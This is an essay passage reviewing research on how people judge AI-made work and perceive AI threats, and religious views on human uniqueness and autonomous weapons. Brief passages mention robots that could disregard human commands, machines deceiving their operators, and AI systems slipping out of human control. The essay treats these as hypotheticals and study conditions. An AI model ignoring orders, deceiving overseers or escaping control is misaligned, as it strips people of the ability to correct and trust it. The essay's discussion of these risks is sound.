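The authenticity explanation also has a weakness. In several experiments, the AI label lowered almost every rating, including how profound, moving and meaningful the writing seemed and how much effort seemed to have gone into it. Several of these ratings could explain the penalty about as well as authenticity did. A reader who dislikes a story may mark it down on every question, so a low authenticity score may be a result of the dislike rather than its cause.

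### Whether valuing authenticity is a bias

People often have good reason to care who wrote something, and they can care without believing that humans are superior. Someone who reads a poem about regret can learn what another person went through. If nobody went through it, the reader loses that, even though the words are the same. A museum visitor loses something similar when a Roman coin turns out to be a replica.

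If this were the whole explanation, the penalty would vary in ways that Raj and colleagues mostly did not see. It would be larger for first-person writing, where readers expect to hear about the author's own life. They found some sign of this in readers' enjoyment of poems, but no clear difference when they tried again with prose. The penalty would also shrink when readers judged only quality and coherence, but it did not. A person who used AI would keep some of the credit, but readers marked down joint work about as much as work by AI alone. For pictures, by contrast, Horton and colleagues found that joint work fell between human work and AI work. Readers of creative writing seem to apply a general discount to anything involving AI, regardless of what was lost in the particular case.

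People who rate AI-labelled writing lower may not act on that judgment. The economist Martin Abel reports an experiment in which 654 people read the start of a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI, and could then pay money or do some work to read the rest. They rated the AI-labelled story lower, but they spent as long reading it and were willing to pay and work as much to finish it. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing over AI writing. Some people's ratings may therefore reflect a principle rather than how much they enjoyed the story.

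*Penalizing Transparency?* (Cheong et al., 2025) found that both people and language models rated writing lower when its author disclosed using AI. A language model has no obvious stake in human uniqueness and presumably learned to do this from human writing. People can learn it from one another too, without feeling threatened by a story ChatGPT wrote, so the study gives another reason not to assume that people mark down AI work out of pride.

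The penalty is also compatible with machine writing being bad. In PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, Raj says the experiments do not address the quality of machine writing "at all", because readers always judged the same text under different labels. A reader who marks down a prizewinning story because of a false label misjudges that story, but could still be right to expect less from most AI fiction.

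### Judging a machine's reasoning

People can dislike machine-made art and still think machines are clever, so tests of how people judge reasoning bear more directly on machine intelligence. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked 129 students at a Chinese university to give two short texts a score out of five for logic. Both texts discussed why Chinese children lack critical thinking skills. The Chinese company Baidu's chatbot wrote one, and a student wrote the other.

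Eighty of the students first heard a half-hour lecture on logical argument. On average, they rated the AI text 3.46 and the student's text 3.78. The other 49, who had no lecture, rated the AI text 3.56 and the student's 4.20. Only the gap in the group without the lecture was statistically reliable. The lecture made students more critical of the human text but did not change their view of the AI text.

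The students often gave one-sided reasons for their preferences. Those who preferred the human text praised it as coherent, though the researchers thought it was merely fluent and wandered off the subject. One student who preferred the AI text wrote, "Oops, the first one was written by AI, but I prefer the first one." Students in this group praised the text's evidence without noticing that the chatbot had invented its sources.

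Cun and colleagues then gave the two texts to 233 more students, along with 23 statements about AI writing. Students' opinions about the logic of AI writing best predicted which text they preferred. The researchers conclude that people judge a machine's reasoning by what they already think of machines, and attribute this to anthropocentrism.

This conclusion has several problems. The students read two different texts, so they may have preferred the human one because they found it better. Nobody told them which text was AI-written, but about 90% guessed correctly, so their ratings could reflect their expectations, the style of the text, or both. They also seem to have rated the texts before giving their opinions of AI writing, so reading a poor argument by a chatbot may have lowered their opinion of chatbots' logic.

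Even the direction of the link is uncertain. In the averages Cun and colleagues report, students who preferred the AI text had a lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46 on a six-point scale) than those who preferred the student's text (3.76). A prejudice against machines would produce the opposite pattern. The researchers may have swapped two labels, but their conclusion depends on which average belongs to which group.

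They also did not measure what the students believed about humans. They describe both the belief that machines cannot think and the belief that AI could be conscious as anthropocentric, since both use the human mind as the standard. But if opposite opinions about AI both count as signs of anthropocentrism, then anthropocentrism cannot explain why people hold one and not the other. Familiarity may explain more, because students who often used AI had a better opinion of its logic than those who used it occasionally.

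Researchers could avoid most of these problems by giving all participants the same argument but varying its label, as they have done with paintings and stories. They would also need to measure participants' belief in human uniqueness beforehand.

### When humanlike machines lower people's view of humans

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that a machine that seems more human can lead people to insist less, rather than more, on what sets humans apart. Their explanation starts from a known pattern: after thinking about a politician involved in a scandal, people trust politicians in general less, because the example affects their idea of the whole group. Kim and McGill suggest that a machine with apparent feelings seems close enough to human to affect people's idea of humans in the same way. Since people still credit the machine with less of a mind than a person, it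 lowers their view of people.

In the first experiment, 195 people watched a video of the humanoid robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance credited it with more of a mind and were more willing to support harsh treatment of workers, such as replacing factory meals with shakes or housing staff in tiny capsule rooms. Support was low in both groups, averaging 3.04 on a seven-point scale among those who saw dancing and 2.64 among those who saw parkour.

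Kim and McGill then tested when this happens. In a study of 451 people, some also read that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays. In another study, 651 people each read about one of three AI services. Participants in both studies rated how much people in general lack human qualities, for instance by being "mechanical and cold, like a robot". Higher scores mean that participants saw people as less human.

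| What people saw or read about | Average score (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Robot with ordinary abilities, dancing | 3.32 |
| Robot with ordinary abilities, doing parkour | 2.99 |
| Robot with superhuman vision, dancing | 2.83 |
| Robot with superhuman vision, doing parkour | 3.16 |
| AI therapist that responds to emotions | 3.12 |
| AI that makes medical diagnoses | 2.92 |
| Program that summarizes survey answers | 2.86 |

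When the dancing robot had superhuman vision, the effect reversed, and it led people to see humans as more human. Kim and McGill argue that X-ray vision makes the robot an obviously different kind of thing, so people contrast themselves with it. The AI that was clever but not emotionally responsive made no reliable difference. All these effects are small.

In a fourth experiment, 280 people read one of two articles, which said that AI either had astonishing emotional abilities or was still poor at understanding emotion. They then placed AI and an ordinary person on a scale from 0, a mindless object, to 100, a mature human. The first article raised AI's position from 27 to 41 and lowered the person's from 83 to 78. Participants next read about harsh working conditions at Amazon and chose between an Amazon and a Costco gift card as a possible prize. Of those who had read the first article,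 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% of the others. Kim and McGill take this as a sign that the first group cared less about the workers, but an article praising AI might also have made a technology company more attractive.

Kim and McGill considered whether people were treating others worse because they felt threatened. In the second experiment, they asked participants whether the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence. Controlling for the answers did not change the result.

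These findings don't directly contradict Santoro and Monin's, because a person can consider warmth more essential to being human and still judge that most people are rather cold. But the findings show that people don't automatically defend human distinctness when a machine resembles them. Santoro and Monin's readers emphasized traits they thought AI lacked, such as love and humour. If machines come to seem loving and funny, people may see fewer differences to emphasize, and Kim and McGill's effect could become the more common one.

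### From low ratings to low concern

None of these experiments measured whether people take the dangers of AI less seriously. Someone's opinion that a machine's poem is hollow doesn't show whether they think a machine could break into a power station's computers. Millet and colleagues linked a belief in human uniqueness to a lower opinion of machine art, but connecting that belief to the dismissal of AI risk would also require evidence that people with low opinions of machines are less concerned about the dangers.

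People might mark down a machine's work and worry about the machine at the same time. Malecki and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, cite a study in which people saw ChatGPT as more of a realistic threat and more of a symbolic threat, which is close to identity threat, after reading a non-fiction text attributed to it. Measuring only how well people liked the text would not have shown this increase.

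## Whether people who think humans unique fear machines less

Believing that humans are unique could make people fear machines less, because they expect no machine ever to rival a human mind. It could also make them more fearful, since a machine that seems to be catching up endangers something they value. Turing's "heads in the sand" objection combines the two predictions, because the people he had in mind dread thinking machines and therefore persuade themselves that there will never be any.

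To test these predictions, researchers have to separate three easily confused responses: disliking a machine, doubting its ability and discounting its danger. A translator who lost work to a program can hate it, admit that it translates well, and never have wondered whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The claim about AI risk concerns discounting danger, but psychologists have mostly measured dislike.

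### Robots that look human

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten proposed in *Blurring human-machine distinctions* (2016) that people resist very humanlike robots because such robots blur the line between humans and machines. They showed each of 182 people photographs of one of three kinds of robot. Mechanical robots had no human features, humanoids had a roughly human body with visible machinery, and androids were close copies of real people. Participants rated, from one to seven, how much the robot might damage humans and their identity. Androids averaged 3.23, humanoids 2.62 and mechanical robots 2.19. All three averages are below the midpoint, so people on the whole disagreed that the robots were harmful, but less firmly for androids.

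How human the robot looked to participants accounted for the difference. How much of a mind they thought it had did not.

In a second study, 51 psychology students, 49 of them women, rated all three kinds of robot. They thought androids blurred the line between humans and machines most (4.47, against 2.72 for humanoids and 1.73 for mechanical robots) and again expected the most damage from them (4.16, against 3.08 and 2.78). How much they thought a robot blurred the line statistically explained part of the damage they expected from it. But the students answered all the questions in one sitting, and someone who simply found androids creepy might have agreed with both sets of statements.

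The damage scale also mixes identity threat with realistic threat. One statement was that the robot "seems to lessen the value of human existence", and another was that it would soon control humans. Ferrari and colleagues found that people who agreed with one statement tended to agree with the others, and called for research that separates the two threats.

Participants could not learn from the photographs what the robots could do. One of the mechanical robots was a four-legged machine that Toshiba built to explore the damaged Fukushima nuclear plant, and it may well have been more capable than an android that mainly sits and talks. People's concern depended on how the robots looked, which is a poor guide to danger and cannot help anyone judge software that has no body.

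The students in the second study also completed a questionnaire about how highly they regarded humanity. Their answers did not affect any of the results, but with only 51 students, Ferrari and colleagues could easily have missed an effect. They also cite a survey by Karl MacDorman and Steven Entezari, in which Americans who saw humans and robots as mutually exclusive categories found androids eerier and felt less warmth towards them. This fits the prediction that people who believe humans are unique feel more threatened, but finding androids eerie is a form of dislike and doesn't show that people think they are dangerous.

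### Robots that outperform or disobey people

Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, measured the two threats separately. They showed 311 Americans a four-minute documentary-style film that included an interview with either Geminoid HI-2, an android built to look like its engineer, or NAO, a humanoid robot that is clearly a machine. Viewers were told either that new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as weightlifting, tennis and chess, or only that new robots could do these tasks. They then rated the threat from robots in general and their support for government-funded robotics research.

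| Robot and claim about ability | Realistic threat (1 to 7) | Identity threat (1 to 7) | Support for research (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android, outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 | 5.12 |
| Android, can do the tasks | 4.33 | 3.87 | 5.94 |
| Humanoid, outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 | 5.85 |
| Humanoid, can do the tasks | 4.49 | 3.74 | 5.21 |

Hearing that robots outperform humans made viewers feel more threatened only if they had seen the android, not the less humanlike NAO. This surprised Yogeeswaran and colleagues, who had expected the claim to have this effect whichever robot people saw. A robot that outperforms people at physical and mental tasks could take their jobs whether or not it looks human, so the viewers who saw NAO may have been too calm. They probably did not think NAO was less capable, because people in a pilot study had rated the two robots about equally capable.

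In *Can we control it?*, Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck (2017) showed Americans a video of robots at work. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and others that the robots could only obey. Viewers in the first group saw robots in general as a greater realistic threat and a greater threat to human identity, disliked them more and were more opposed to robotics research. Both threats helped explain the dislike and opposition, but realistic threat was often the stronger mediator. This is reasonable, because a robot that can ignore an order to stop is a safety problem whether or not people think humans are unique.

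In the 2016 experiment, too, opposition to research was more closely linked to realistic threat than to identity threat. The two threats had a correlation of 0.65, where zero means no link and one means a perfect link. People who felt that robots endangered human uniqueness therefore tended to think that robots endangered jobs and safety as well, which is some evidence against the idea that attachment to uniqueness makes people feel safe.

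But people can score low on identity threat either because they do not care whether humans are unique or because they are so sure of it that no robot could change their minds. The claim about AI describes the second group, the complacent believers. A questionnaire about threat does not distinguish the two groups, so researchers also have to ask people what they believe about humans.

### People who believe in human uniqueness

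In February and March 2025, Sikorski, Łukasik and colleagues surveyed 296 students at Polish universities for *Identifying Barriers Hindering the Acceptance of Generative AI as a Work Associate* (2025). They used questionnaires that psychologists had written about robots, replacing the word "robot" with "artificial intelligence". One measured belief in human uniqueness, and two others measured anxiety about interacting with AI and fear of AI with humanlike features, such as emotions. The researchers also wrote a four-item scale, AGAWA, to measure willingness to work with generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. Its items include whether such AI will help people in their jobs and whether using it raises a moral objection.

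Students who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were less willing to work with AI, but the correlation was only −0.23. Willingness was much more strongly correlated with anxiety about interacting with AI (−0.56) and fear of humanlike AI (−0.44). Sikorski and colleagues conclude that emotional reactions matter more than belief in uniqueness. Their figures support an even stronger conclusion, because among students who were equally anxious about interacting with AI, the correlation between belief in uniqueness and willingness is about 0.07, close to zero.

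People who believed more strongly in human uniqueness were more anxious about AI. The belief had a correlation of about 0.50 with both anxiety about interacting with AI and fear of humanlike AI. This is the most informative result for the two predictions, because the correlations should have been negative if the belief mainly reassured people.

Sikorski and colleagues explain the pattern as a "motivated effort" to preserve human uniqueness and moral superiority, but they did not measure motives. Anxiety about AI could also strengthen belief in human uniqueness, if anxious students comfort themselves with the thought that humans are irreplaceable. In that case the students would resemble the people Turing described, except that the thought has not relieved their anxiety much.

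Nor is anxiety about dealing with AI the same as thinking it dangerous. A person can dread talking to a chatbot as others dread talking on the telephone. The survey did include three statements closer to the point, which the researchers left out of their final scale:

- Generative AI does not threaten my future job.
- I am not worried that it might soon replace knowledge workers entirely.
- It will not surpass human intellectual abilities in my lifetime.

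Students who agreed with one of these statements tended to agree with the others, as one would expect if doubting AI's ability makes people less worried. But the answers correlated too weakly to form a reliable scale, and the worries were about work, not catastrophe. Sikorski and colleagues have put the students' answers in a public repository, so anyone could check whether the students who believed in human uniqueness also expected AI to fall short.

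### The same face with two labels

People may also dislike a robot merely because it is not human. In *Anti-Robot Speciesism*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2025) use that term for a tendency to deny robots humanlike qualities in order to favour one's own species. To test for this, they showed people a photograph of a human and told some of them that it was an advanced robot. In one experiment, the pictured employee worked in a pharmacy. On a scale from zero to ten, participants' comfort with shopping there averaged 9.11 if they thought the employee was human and 5.35 if they thought it was a robot. Their ratings of the employee's consciousness and soul averaged 8.60 for the human and 1.68 for the robot.

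In another experiment, the researchers told participants that the robots would be "completely indistinguishable from humans in every way" and could do everything that human employees do at work. People still rated a robot lower than a human on consciousness, empathy and similar qualities, and were less keen on a shop that employed the robot. De Freitas and colleagues regard this as irrational. But the description covered how the robots look, move, talk and work. A follower of John Searle could accept this description and still deny that the robots are conscious, so the participants may not have been underrating what the robots could do.

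In a further experiment, participants rated statements of human superiority, such as "Morally, robots will always count for less than humans", two days before the main survey. Among the 610 people in the final sample, the roughly two-thirds with higher scores rated a shop with a perfectly humanlike robot 1.27 points lower than one with a human. Among those with lower scores, ratings of the two shops did not reliably differ. So belief in human superiority predicts dislike of robots, as it predicted low ratings for art labelled AI-made.

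People also have reasons other than pride or a threatened identity to deny that a machine has a mind. When 519 people read about humanlike robots, some learned that the robots worked in radioactive mines until the radiation destroyed them. These participants rated the robots' capacity to understand harm at 40 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 47 among people who read nothing about mines. They also showed less moral concern for the robots, at 35 compared with 51. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people play down a robot's mind to feel better about using it, as meat-eaters do with farm animals.

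### Arguing that robots can have minds

If believing that humans are unique makes people overlook the danger machines pose, then weakening that belief should make machines seem more dangerous. An experiment by De Freitas and colleagues comes close to testing this. They showed 200 people a video of a professor arguing either that robots could have conscious minds like ours or that they could not. Participants wrote about why the arguments were probably true, which helps to change attitudes. They then saw a picture of Erica, a humanoid robot, and rated how threatening such robots are.

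| Rating (0 to 10) | After hearing that robots cannot have minds | After hearing that robots can have minds |
|---|---|---|
| Robots could have conscious minds | 3.02 | 6.36 |
| Comfort in a shop staffed by such robots | 3.88 | 5.11 |
| Threat to human distinctiveness | 4.08 | 5.06 |
| Threat to jobs | 6.35 | 6.09 |
| Threat to human safety | 4.33 | 4.21 |

The video changed people's ratings of robot consciousness by more than three points but had no detectable effect on how dangerous they thought robots were. People who felt that human distinctiveness was under more threat were also more comfortable with the robots, so the experiment distinguishes identity threat from dislike.

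With about 100 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a rise in perceived danger of up to roughly 0.7 points. Participants were also rating a shop assistant, and might have answered differently about a system that runs a power grid. The professor argued about consciousness rather than ability, and someone persuaded that a robot could be conscious would not necessarily think it could do anything new.

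Each participant could also direct a one-dollar donation to one of two groups. The researchers described the American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Robots as advancing humanlike robots, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as working to prevent them. Half of those who had heard that robots can have minds chose the first group, compared with 40% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

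### Feeling and acting alone

A machine can act without human direction even if it feels nothing. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) examined autonomy and sentience separately in four experiments with 2,702 Americans. All of them read about Corion, an imaginary AI assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In the autonomous version, Corion turns itself on when a cool breeze enters the room, stops calculating and decides to read about wind. In the sentient version, it feels intense pleasure at the breeze. Participants then rated how harmful AI in general might be, for example to future generations.

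Autonomy increased perceived harm in all three experiments that varied it. Sentience increased perceived harm only in the experiment that varied sentience alone. It made no reliable difference in the two larger experiments, where participants also learned whether Corion was autonomous.

Pauketat and colleagues think sentience may have seemed threatening in the Corion experiment because people assume a machine that feels must also act for itself. People who read only that Corion had feelings rated its autonomy about 37 points higher on a 100-point scale than people who read that it had none.

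The same assumption could lead some believers in human uniqueness to overlook a real danger, because they are sure that machines cannot feel and infer that machines cannot act independently either. People who don't make that inference can deny that machines feel anything and still be as worried as anyone. Believers are therefore more likely to overlook a danger if they think humans are unique in having free will or self-direction than if they think the unique trait is love or the capacity for pain.

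These effects on perceived harm were small. Autonomy raised it by about half a point on a seven-point scale in the first experiment, and explained only 0.3% of the variation in the largest experiment. This is unsurprising, since one story about an imaginary assistant gives people little reason to change their view of AI in general. Autonomy did not increase support for banning advanced AI, although people who saw more harm tended to favour bans. The results show which qualities make a machine seem threatening, but Pauketat and colleagues did not measure what participants believed about humans, so they could not test whether people who think humans unique are slower to see those qualities.

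### What the public and AI researchers expect

The public is more inclined than AI researchers to think that machines will never have subjective experience, which means perceiving and feeling the world from one's own point of view. If doubting machines made people feel safe, the public should therefore be calmer than researchers in at least one respect. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2024 survey of 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median member of the public saw a 25% chance that AI will never have subjective experience, compared with 10% for the median researcher.

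The groups also disagreed about what AI could do without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to match humans as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. Researchers were more willing to believe AI could reach human level without it. For each task in the survey, no more than half of them thought it necessary. The public's answers resemble the inference about Corion, in that many people treat feeling as a condition for ability.

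Yet the public was the more cautious group.

| Statement | Public who agreed | AI researchers who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| AI with subjective experience is more dangerous to humanity than AI without it | 59% | 46% |
| Governments should regulate AI with subjective experience now | 66% | 41% |
| Developers should never choose to build AI with subjective experience | 41% | 17% |
| Developers should introduce safeguards now | 85% | 68% |

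This is fairly weak evidence against a simple link between doubting machines and feeling safe. The groups differ in many other ways. Researchers know more about the technology, and many have careers that depend on building it. Group averages also cannot show whether the members of the public who doubted AI most worried least. And most of the questions about danger and regulation concerned AI that has subjective experience. A person who is certain that such AI will never exist can agree that it would be dangerous without worrying about it.

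Many people worry about AI without believing it has feelings. Pauketat and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 48% of American adults agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues a year later, the typical member of the public put the chance that any existing AI had subjective experience at 5%. The surveys used different samples, but their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that people fear a machine only if they see a humanlike mind in it.

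### How to test both predictions at once

A better survey would ask people how special they believe humans are, how capable they think AI is and how dangerous they think it is, then compare the answers person by person. It would need separate questions on whether humans differ in kind from machines, whether they are superior to machines and whether they are exempt from extinction. The questions about ability should name tasks that matter for a catastrophe, such as breaking into a power company's computers or running a long project unsupervised, and should not mention feelings. The questions about danger should ask for the probability of a catastrophe by a given date. The survey should also ask how much people like AI, so that researchers do not mistake dislike for fear.

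If believing that humans are unique makes people complacent, believers should rate AI as less capable and therefore consider a catastrophe less likely. If the belief makes people feel threatened, believers should consider a catastrophe more likely than nonbelievers who rate AI as equally capable.

Belief in human uniqueness could calm some people and frighten others, depending on how able they think machines are, which would make perceived ability a moderator. Believers who think machines are far behind humans might be less afraid than average, while those who think machines are catching up might be more afraid. On average, believers would then seem to fear machines about as much as everyone else, and researchers who tested only for an overall link would wrongly conclude that the belief makes no difference.

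An experiment could test whether belief in human uniqueness makes people complacent about AI or threatened by it. It would show a random half of the participants strong evidence of what AI can do, such as a recording of an AI system finishing a long software project unsupervised. Complacent believers should explain the evidence away and change their estimates less than other people do. Threatened believers should become more worried than other people who saw the same evidence. The timing would matter, because the Polish students and the 2024 survey respondents answered before the AI proofs of 2026, when it was easier to believe that machines were far behind.

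## Religious defenders of human uniqueness who disagree about the danger

The Catholic Church is among the firmest defenders of the belief that humans are unique, and its leaders have repeatedly warned about autonomous weapons and the loss of human control. Those warnings would be surprising if the belief made people complacent about AI. Another firm defender is the Discovery Institute, a Seattle think tank best known for promoting intelligent design, the view that living things show signs of a designer. Its writers on AI often argue that machines will never have minds, and one of them wants the United States to keep developing the kind of weapons that the Church wants governments to ban.

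### Two meanings of intelligence

In January 2025 two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on human and artificial intelligence that Pope Francis had approved. *Antiqua et Nova* objects to using the word "intelligence" in the same sense for both. It says that AI researchers define intelligence by function, so that a system is intelligent if it gives the right responses, however it arrives at them. It gives Turing's test as an example.

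They hold that human intelligence belongs to the whole person. They follow the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas in distinguishing reason, which works through an argument step by step, from intellect, which grasps a truth directly. In their view, people use reason and intellect through their bodies and relationships, and can learn from an illness, a reconciliation or a sunset. Because an AI system has no body or life story and learns from data, they conclude that it has "sophisticated abilities to perform tasks, but not the ability to think".

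The dicasteries believe that humans differ in kind from machines. They also quote Augustine's view that reason makes humans superior to other animals. Their position is broader than the theological objection that Turing answered, which depended on the soul alone. They hold that body and soul form a single nature, so God would have to give a machine more than a soul to make it think as people do.

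They write that AI produces text and images with a speed and skill that "often rivals or surpasses what humans can do". Some of the limits they mention sound temporary, as when they say that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment". But they add in a footnote that even if a future system appeared truly intelligent, it "would still remain functional in nature". Nothing a machine did could change their minds, any more than it could change Edward Feser's. This makes their view very hard to test, but it also means they can admit what machines do without weakening their own position. Unlike someone who rests human uniqueness on chess or mathematics, they have no motive to belittle each new success.

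The dicasteries worry about equating human and machine intelligence. If intelligence is just the ability to do certain tasks, they argue, people may come to value each other for the work they can do. The dicasteries base a person's dignity on being created in the image of God, so an unborn child or an unconscious patient has as much dignity as anyone else. They say that this dignity underpins human rights.

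### What the Vatican fears

The Church does not teach that humans are exempt from disaster, and the dicasteries write of the need to keep humanity "from spiraling into self-destruction". They also reject the "myth of progress", the belief that new technology will solve ecological problems by itself, and call this kind of human-centred thinking a "distorted anthropocentrism".

They list many dangers from AI, including job losses, surveillance, fake videos, the power of a few large companies, and lonely people turning to chatbots for companionship. They also say that lethal autonomous weapons, which find and strike targets without direct human intervention, are a grave concern because these weapons lack the human capacity for moral judgment. The belief in human uniqueness is one of the reasons for this warning. If a machine could judge right and wrong as well as a person can, this objection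 to letting it choose whom to kill would no longer apply.

They also say that existential risk "demands serious attention", citing some AI researchers' fear that machines able to kill on their own could develop into machines that threaten the survival of humanity. But in the next paragraph they call such risks theoretical and say that "the more immediate and pressing concern" is misuse by people with malicious intentions.

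Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, devoted his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, to AI. He signed *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's letter on industrial labour (Holy See Press Office, *Presentation of the Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). Leo XIV describes what machines lack in terms of experience, writing that so-called artificial intelligences have no body, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from the inside what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. None of this limits how well a machine can calculate or plan.

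In the encyclical he also demands that people "disarm" AI. At the encyclical's presentation on 25 May, according to Mares in *Pope Leo XIV tells Vatican press conference AI must be ‘disarmed’*, the pope said this demand came from talking to industry leaders, including "very troubling voices" who warned of autonomous weapons beyond effective human governance. By his own account, testimony about the technology persuaded him, and his belief in human uniqueness did not stop him from listening to it.

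The Associated Press' *Pope says 'most urgent' challenge facing AI race is need for institutional* (2026) adds that the pope used the encyclical to call for robust regulation and to urge developers to put the common good before profit. In July the Vatican hosted an assembly of Nobel laureates that ended with a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that the organizers presented the meeting as a result of the encyclical.

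### The Pope's remarks of October 2026

On 30 October Leo addressed AI researchers at the Vatican. The Pontifical Academy for Life, which advises the Church on bioethics, organized the meeting with the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the risks of AI.

Leo XIV (2026), in *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, said that machines are tools, not persons, and criticized proposals to give AI systems rights or legal personhood. He gave a practical reason for this criticism, although he had just quoted the encyclical's account of what machines lack. In the English version in Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he says that personhood risks "leaving those who suffer harm to confront a faceless entity". For instance, if the law treated an AI trading program as a person, an investor it had ruined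 might have to sue the program instead of the company that ran it.

He also said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must always remain under human control that is "effective, informed and responsible". Formal approval alone would not meet this standard. An officer with ten seconds to confirm each target that a computer selects has some control, but it is hardly informed. He encouraged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

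### Marks on what computers cannot compute

Robert J. Marks, an electrical engineer at Baylor University in Texas, has directed the Discovery Institute's centre for the study of natural and artificial intelligence. In *Non-Computable You* (2022), subtitled "What You Do That Artificial Intelligence Never Will", he argues from mathematics:

- A computer can only carry out algorithms, which are step-by-step procedures.
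- No algorithm can do certain things. Turing proved in 1936, for example, that no program can work out for every possible program whether it will eventually stop.
- A faster computer has the same limits, because it only carries out the same kind of procedure more quickly.
- Creativity, understanding and conscious experience are not algorithmic.
- Therefore no computer will ever have them.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth step, which Turing's proof does not support. Marks defends that step with examples instead. He argues that nobody can explain the taste of a fruit to a man born without taste or smell, so nobody could write that experience into a program. He also uses Searle's Chinese room to argue that computers do not understand.

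Marks uses the Lovelace test for creativity, which the computer scientist Selmer Bringsjord and two colleagues proposed in 2001. Roughly, a program passes if it produces something its designers cannot explain. Marks thinks no program has passed, including AlphaGo. Its Move 37 surprised the experts, but its designers had built it to play Go well.

Turing's reply to the mathematical objection applies here too, since nobody has proved that human minds are free of such limits. The example of taste shows that words cannot convey an experience. But engineers do not put most of what a modern AI system learns into words, so the example gives little reason to think a machine could never have experiences.

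The Lovelace test depends on what counts as an explanation. The designers of a large language model cannot trace how it reached most of its answers, so by a strict standard many models pass. If "engineers trained the model to do mathematics" counts as an explanation, no model could pass. By that standard a student's original proof would not be creative either, since her teachers trained her to do mathematics.

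The AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not contradict the theorems that Marks cites. A program can search through possible proofs one by one and will eventually find a proof if one exists, though the search might take billions of years. The AI proof shows that a machine can do extremely hard things without doing anything non-computable. Dangerous tasks probably do not require anything non-computable either. To break into a bank's computers, a machine needs a method that works on the bank's programs, not one that works on every possible program.

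Marks warns that complex AI systems can behave in ways their designers did not expect, and wants experts to design and test them carefully. But he treats AI as a tool and rejects the idea that it could become conscious and take over. In an earlier book, *The Case for Killer Robots: Why America's Military Needs to Continue Development of Lethal AI* (2020), he argues that America's rivals will develop such weapons whatever America does.

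### Smith on human rights

Wesley J. Smith, a lawyer who chairs the Discovery Institute's Center on Human Exceptionalism, is more concerned with ethics than with computers. He set out his view in *A Rat Is a Pig Is a Dog Is a Boy* (2010), a book against the animal rights movement. Some philosophers think a being's moral standing depends on abilities such as self-awareness. Smith objects that newborns and people with severe dementia would then count for less than other humans, and perhaps less than some animals. He argues that human rights can be universal only if people hold them simply because they are human.

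Smith also bases duties on human exceptionalism. A lion does no wrong when it kills a zebra, but a person who tortures a dog does, because humans are a species of moral agents. He therefore thinks animal welfare laws depend on human exceptionalism. He does not think anyone has to be religious to accept this, whereas the Vatican bases human dignity on God.

Smith applied the same reasoning to AI in *AI Machines: Things, Not Persons*, a 2015 essay for the magazine *First Things*. He argued that a machine, however sophisticated, would not be alive and could have no rights. He worries most that people will weaken the special standing of humans by extending personhood to animals, rivers or machines.

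His argument shows that making rights depend on intelligence has drawbacks, but rights could depend on something else, such as the capacity to suffer. That would protect babies and people with dementia, though it would also protect many animals and might not protect someone in a permanent coma. Giving some protection to another kind of being also need not reduce the protection humans have.

Smith's view of rights is a claim about what matters, so it implies nothing about what machines will be able to do. If anything, it gives people a stronger reason to prevent human extinction. Some people who dismiss the danger from AI think that smarter beings ought to replace us, but that prospect couldn't console anyone who agrees with Smith. Catholic Culture's *MIT physics professor hails Vatican’s ‘strong moral leadership’ on AI* reports that at the October meeting the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs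 the Future of Life Institute, quoted a leading AI executive's prediction that "We'll be the first species ever to design our own descendants".

### The same belief and opposite advice

Marks and the Vatican agree that an autonomous weapon understands nothing and that people are responsible for what it does. The Vatican quotes Pope Francis's conclusion that "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being." Marks concludes that the American military should keep building autonomous weapons. Their shared belief in human uniqueness cannot explain why they disagree.

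Their views on war better explain the disagreement. The dicasteries regard war as a last resort and fear that autonomous weapons will set off an arms race and make war easier to start. Marks is more afraid that the United States will lose such a race.

Both positions are consistent, because a weapon, like Searle's Chinese room, can do harm without understanding anything. Someone who denies that machines understand can still fear what machines do, as Marks does when he warns about unexpected behaviour, or what people do with them, which is what the dicasteries fear most. It would be a mistake to infer from a machine's lack of understanding that it cannot carry out some task, such as deceiving its operators.

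### Machines with ends of their own

People who see AI as a tool naturally ask who is using it and for what, but are less likely to ask what it might do that none of its users wanted. Marks treats such behaviour mainly as a fault that better design and testing can remove. Smith's case against machine personhood does not address it, since a machine without rights can still be out of control.

The Vatican's texts come closer, because they acknowledge a possible loss of control even though they trace every machine's goals back to humans. The dicasteries write that AI systems "ultimately pursue goals that humans have assigned to them", even when humans cannot reconstruct the paths the systems take. They add that as systems learn more independently, people's ability to keep them serving human purposes "may effectively diminish", and they ask how to make sure that AI works for people and not against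 them.

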